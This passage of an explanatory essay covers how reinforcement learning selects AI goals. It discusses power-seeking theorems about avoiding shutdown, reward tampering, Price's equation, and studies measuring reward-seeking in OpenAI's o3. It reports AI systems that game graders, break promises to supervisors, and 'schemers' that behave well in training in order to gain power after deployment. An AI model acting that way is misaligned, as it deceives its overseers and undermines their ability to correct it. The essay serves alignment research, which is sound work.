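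A transformer can't carry a goal forward indefinitely from one word to the next, because each transfer uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead repeatedly attends to its instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and carries out what remains. When they changed what the attention heads attended to halfway through a task, the model switched to a different task. The goals in this experiment were therefore in the prompt, where anyone could read them. A goal that training had put into the weights, which is the kind Wentworth wanted a theorem to predict, would be harder to find.

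## What reinforcement learning itself selects

The goals a network ends up with depend on how training changes its weights. Most selection theorems describe policies that already perform well and don't address how training produced them. A well-known result about power shows how much this omission can matter.

### Power-seeking and optimal policies

In 2021 Alex Turner and four colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep more options available. Suppose a robot at a fork will be switched off if it goes left, but can settle in any of three rooms if it goes right. The reward depends only on where the robot ends up, so going left is optimal only if being switched off is the best of the four outcomes.

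There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the endings. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The proof is that we can turn every distribution that makes left optimal into three that make right optimal, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for any one of the three rooms.

The general theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of the futures available after another. For any choice of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average across many reward functions. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, going left has an average value of 0.5 and going right 0.75. An agent that is off has very few futures,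 so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids being switched off.

"Most" here refers to a count of reward functions, and engineers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem also covers only optimal policies. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability, which roughly means that moving the rewards around moves the agent's choices. A robot that finds the best ending 70 percent of the time, and otherwise picks an ending at random, still goes right in three quarters of cases. But a robot that never tried going right during training may keep going left however we shuffle the rewards, in which case it isn't retargetable and neither theorem applies to it.

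Turner later worried that the 2021 paper was misleading people into using optimal policies to predict what reinforcement learning would produce, and wrote that he sometimes wanted to retract it. The mathematics is correct, but its implications for a trained system depend on whether training redirects the system's choices when the reward changes.

### What reward does to a network

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not the optimization target. In most reinforcement learning, the network never receives the reward as an input. The training code uses the reward to compute how to change the weights, and the change strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner compared reward to a chisel that shapes the network, and thought that agents trained this way would not come to value reward above all else.

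*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example from Turner of a robot with a rule for grabbing trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. Suppose a counter on the bin supplies the robot's reward. The robot could get far more reward by tampering with the counter than by collecting trash, so a policy that maximizes reward would tamper. But if the robot never touches the counter during training, no update strengthens tampering. It may finish training with a rule about trash and nothing that refers to the counter.

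A small model makes this more exact. Suppose an agent has two behaviours, A and B, and A earns 0.2 more reward on average. Let each behaviour's share of the agent's attempts, *p*, grow in proportion to the amount by which its reward *r* exceeds the agent's average reward *R*:

d*p*/d*t* = *p* × (*r* − *R*)

The odds of A against B then grow in proportion to *e*^(0.2*t*), where *t* is the amount of training. Their shares compound much like those of competing lineages, although here only the average reward matters. If A starts at 1 percent, its odds are 1 to 99, and it reaches parity when *e*^(0.2*t*) = 99, at *t* ≈ 23. If it starts at one in a million, it reaches parity at *t* ≈ 69.

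| A's starting share | *t* = 25 | *t* = 50 | *t* = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The optimal policy in every row is to always choose A, so a theorem about optimal policies can't distinguish the rows. But if training stops at *t* = 50, the first agent nearly always chooses A and the second almost never does.

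This model overstates how quickly rare behaviours spread. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a behaviour only when it tries it. If we give each behaviour its own adjustable number and follow the slope of the average reward, the logarithm of the odds grows at a rate of 2 × 0.2 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny when *p* is tiny. With a step size of 1, a behaviour that starts at 1 percent reaches parity at about *t* = 270, and one that starts at one in a million reaches it at about 2.5 million. The rarer behaviour takes more than 9,000 times as long, compared with three times as long in the previous model. These figures also assume that the agent makes enough attempts for the averages to hold. In 100,000 attempts, a one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 90 percent chance of never occurring.

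In real networks, however, different behaviours depend on the same weights. Rewarding one behaviour can therefore raise the chance of a similar one that the agent has never tried, so a behaviour's share can sometimes grow even if it starts at zero.

Agents in training also make many mistakes, which optimal policies never do. Suppose a robot can cross a gap on a narrow ledge for a reward of 10, or go the long way round for 9, and gets nothing if it falls. While the robot still falls on one ledge crossing in five, the ledge earns 8 on average, so training makes the long way round more likely. By the time the robot is steady enough for the ledge to be better, it may rarely try the ledge.

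Language models begin reinforcement learning with strong habits from pretraining, so what it selects depends heavily on how common each habit is at the start. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of text and then used reinforcement learning to improve their mathematics. The models converged on one dominant style of answer already present in their pretraining data. That style could not have been predicted from the reward alone, because it varied with model size even when the pretraining mixture was the same. Smaller models converged on answers resembling computer code, and larger ones on ordinary language.

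### When rewards are equal

If A and B earn the same reward, training never changes their relative odds in the model. In a well-known experiment, an agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran right.

Inductive bias decides cases like this. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied it by training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, comparing over 100 training sequences and testing the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environments strongly influenced what the agents went on to pursue. This regularity was found by experiment and would not have followed from any selection theorem.

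### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A trait can also spread even though the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question sound confident, and 60 percent of these are correct, compared with 40 percent of the hesitant ones. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of tone. At the start, 30 percent of all answers are confident and correct, and 20 percent are hesitant and correct. Training removes the wrong answers, but the reward favors neither tone among the correct ones. Once every answer is correct, 60 percent of them sound confident, up from half.

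The biologist George Price published a general equation for such changes in 1970. In the model above, where shares grow in proportion to reward above the average, it takes a simple form. If *z* measures the trait, its average changes at the rate

d(average *z*)/d*t* = Cov(*r*, *z*)

The covariance on the right measures how much reward and the trait vary together. For confidence it is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the share of confident answers initially rises at a rate of 5 percentage points per unit of training. It stops rising when all answers are correct, because reward then no longer varies.

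*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to GRPO, a widely used method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's. In the first test, the policy was a finite table of probabilities, and the reward depended only on a hidden "quality" of each action. The researchers gave the actions a trait whose correlation with quality they could set. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and Price's equation reproduced its path. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not rise or fall. The paper then applies the equation to small language models, measuring some traits in their outputs and others in their internal activity.

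For a table of probabilities, the equation is close to an accounting identity, so a good fit is unsurprising. In practice, it lets anyone who measures the covariance early in training tell which traits are about to spread, including some that the engineers never thought to reward. The equation doesn't predict how the covariance will change later. In a large network, an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and the covariance on a single prompt doesn't include this effect. Price's full equation has a second term for changes between parent and offspring, and a similar term would have to account for these side effects.

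### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Reward-seeking* is behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that scores answers. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for predicting when traits like this will spread. Its lead author, Teun van der Weij, works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. The other six authors come from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research.

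Trait Selection Decomposition is a framework that measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare and test claims they have mostly argued about in words. Its creators checked it across several training pipelines and models. A developer who knew which pressure was making a bad trait spread could remove that pressure instead of training against the trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

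A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can earn reward either by a narrow trick that works in only one environment, such as marking a program's difficult tests to be skipped, or by a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. For every million attempts that achieve nothing, the model starts with 10,000 that use the trick suited to its environment and one that uses the general strategy. Each unit of training multiplies the number of attempts using a rewarded strategy by *e*^0.2. Only the general strategy's gains carry over to other environments. The model gets 100 units of training, divided equally among its environments.

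| Number of environments | Growth of each trick | Growth of the general strategy | Final share using the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 million times | 485 million times | 0.01% |
| 2 | 22,000 times | 485 million times | 69% |
| 10 | 7.4 times | 485 million times | 99.8% |

A trick that works in only one environment keeps its initial advantage over the general strategy when the agent trains only in that environment. If training is split evenly across ten environments, each such trick is reinforced during only a tenth of the training, while the general strategy is reinforced throughout.

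*Physics of RL* studies a more careful toy model and finds a similar trade-off. Enough diversity in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line. The paper presents the link to real training as a hypothesis.

My calculation and the hypothesis probably share the same weakest assumption, which is that gains transfer in full. A model that learns to guess what a unit test checks may learn little about what a human rater likes. Variety also favours every general strategy, including the one developers want, which is to understand the user's request and carry it out. If the grader is always right, this strategy and reward-seeking get the same reward, so variety can't separate them, though mistakes by the grader can. If those mistakes give reward-seeking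 an advantage of just 0.02, it would grow from 1 percent to parity at *t* ≈ 230 in the earlier two-behaviour model.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that seeks reward and a model that aims to do the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo and OpenAI, trained the model further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as though a given claim about the grader were true. They did this because stating the claim in the prompt isn't reliable, as models can be suspicious of such claims.

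A single belief would not be enough. If a model reads that its grader likes a certain style of code and then uses that style, it may have concluded that users like it too, or the documents may simply have brought the style to mind. So the researchers made two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers feature *f* while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. Their measure is

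grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers it) − (rate of *f* when the other authority prefers it)

If the first copy uses *f* in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model influenced by neither authority has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For three neutral features of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed less. Without this control, later versions might have seemed more reward-seeking just because they absorbed the documents better.

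They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the results:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version breaks its promise | 40% | 24% |
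| Late version breaks its promise | 87% | 9% |

The late version would look more trustworthy than the other on a test where honesty appeared to earn the reward, so a developer who relied on that test would choose the wrong version.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to cheat on its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less strongly. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

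This is stronger evidence about a model's internals than an as-if conclusion needs. Changing one belief changed the model's behaviour in tasks that weren't covered in the documents, much as marking a door as locked on a robot's floor plan changes every route that would have gone through it. But the measure doesn't locate the belief or show how the network uses it. It also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

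The results still count against Turner's expectation that agents would not come to pursue reward, at least as a forecast about o3. They don't contradict his account of the mechanism, which is that reward strengthens whatever computations earned it. Reasoning about the grader is one such computation, and a language model's training text contains enough about graders for the model to try it. Højmark and colleagues note that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reason explicitly about what the grader rewards without special prompting. In one example, from a late stage of training aimed at capabilities, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

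The trend comes from one training run, so it is uncertain how general it is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend. Less varied training might explain the difference, as the diversity hypothesis would suggest, but this is only a guess because the two models differ in many other ways. Evidence from other companies is about whether models are aware of the grader, not whether they obey it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor found such awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

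### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a broader way to predict what AI systems will want. They divide a network's cognition into patterns, or computations that influence its actions, and ask which patterns will have influence once the system is in use. The answer depends on how well selection rewards the behaviour that a pattern causes and on how likely the pattern was to arise. They compare this to Bayesian updating, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the prior.

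They work out the first part with a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. When an action earns higher reward, the patterns behind it gain influence, which has further consequences after deployment. A pattern that aims at any point along this chain has a reason to behave well in training. One may aim at passing tests, another at reward itself, and a third at something far down the chain, such as power after deployment. The third would seek reward because it needs to survive training to reach its goal. People call a system with this last type of motive a schemer.

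All three can earn the same reward, and so can a collection of narrow drives that fits the training tasks. Selection on behaviour alone can't distinguish them, for the same reason that training couldn't separate running right from seeking the coin. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the point to reward-seekers, which it treats as one case of a wider class of systems that want some form of success under selection. It warns that members of this class pose different risks. For example, a system that wants a high score on its current task has less reason to plan for the long term than one that wants its successors to share its motives.

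The model helps to list candidates and find the reward errors that would favour one over another. It yields a forecast only if someone supplies the prior, and Mallen and Shlegeris offer arguments about priors but no way to calculate them.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, calculates something like a prior over settings of a network's weights. Sumio Watanabe developed it to describe Bayesian learning in models where many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In this theory, the selection process is Bayes' rule. Learning starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, and each training example shifts probability towards the weights that predicted it well.

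Suppose a region of possible weights has a lowest loss of *L* per example. After *n* examples, its probability is roughly proportional to *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the region's free energy:

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*

The first term is the total loss. In the second term, λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly low-loss weights become rare as we lower the loss threshold. The fraction of the region's weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ.

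For example, take a single weight *w* between −1 and 1. To bring the loss below 0.0001, *w* must be within 0.01 of zero if the loss is *w*², but only within 0.1 if the loss is *w*⁴. The range of good settings is ten times as wide for *w*⁴, and λ is ¼ instead of ½. Solutions with a low λ are called degenerate. Weights that can vary without affecting the loss add nothing to λ.

After *n* examples, Bayes' rule has nearly eliminated any weights whose loss is more than about 1/*n* above the lowest. By this count, the share that remains is proportional to (1/*n*)^λ, or *n*^(−λ). Multiplying by *e*^(−*nL*), the penalty for the lowest loss *L*, and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula *nL* + λ log *n*.

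If two regions have the same loss but their learning coefficients (λ) differ by 1, then after a million examples the region with the lower coefficient, which is the more degenerate one, is about a million times as probable. This gives a precise inductive bias among solutions that the reward or loss does not distinguish. With limited data, degeneracy can also outweigh a worse fit. For example, a solution with a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10 has a lower free energy than one with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 100 until about 104,000 examples, after which the more accurate solution has the lower free energy.

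This is a selection theorem about parameters. It reaches a conclusion about the inside of a network because it assumes a function with adjustable weights, whereas the theorems on regret assume only a policy. But λ is a single number, so we can't tell from it whether a solution contains a world model, a planner or a table, and nobody has shown that agents with separate goals and world models have an unusually low λ.

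The theorem also describes Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Bayes' rule considers all possible weights at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and may never reach a region with lower free energy if the way there passes through worse solutions. Early evidence on how much this matters is fairly encouraging. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues estimated how often small networks would arrive at particular solutions under each process, and found that the two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed small transformers through training and found distinct stages, in most of which the loss fell while the estimated λ rose. The formula leads us to expect this order, with simple solutions giving way to more accurate ones.

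Both studies used prediction tasks, where the training data don't depend on what the network does. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines the training examples, so the standard theorem, which assumes independent examples from a fixed source, doesn't apply directly. If the trash-collecting robot never touches the counter, its data contain no evidence about tampering, however large the number of examples *n* becomes.
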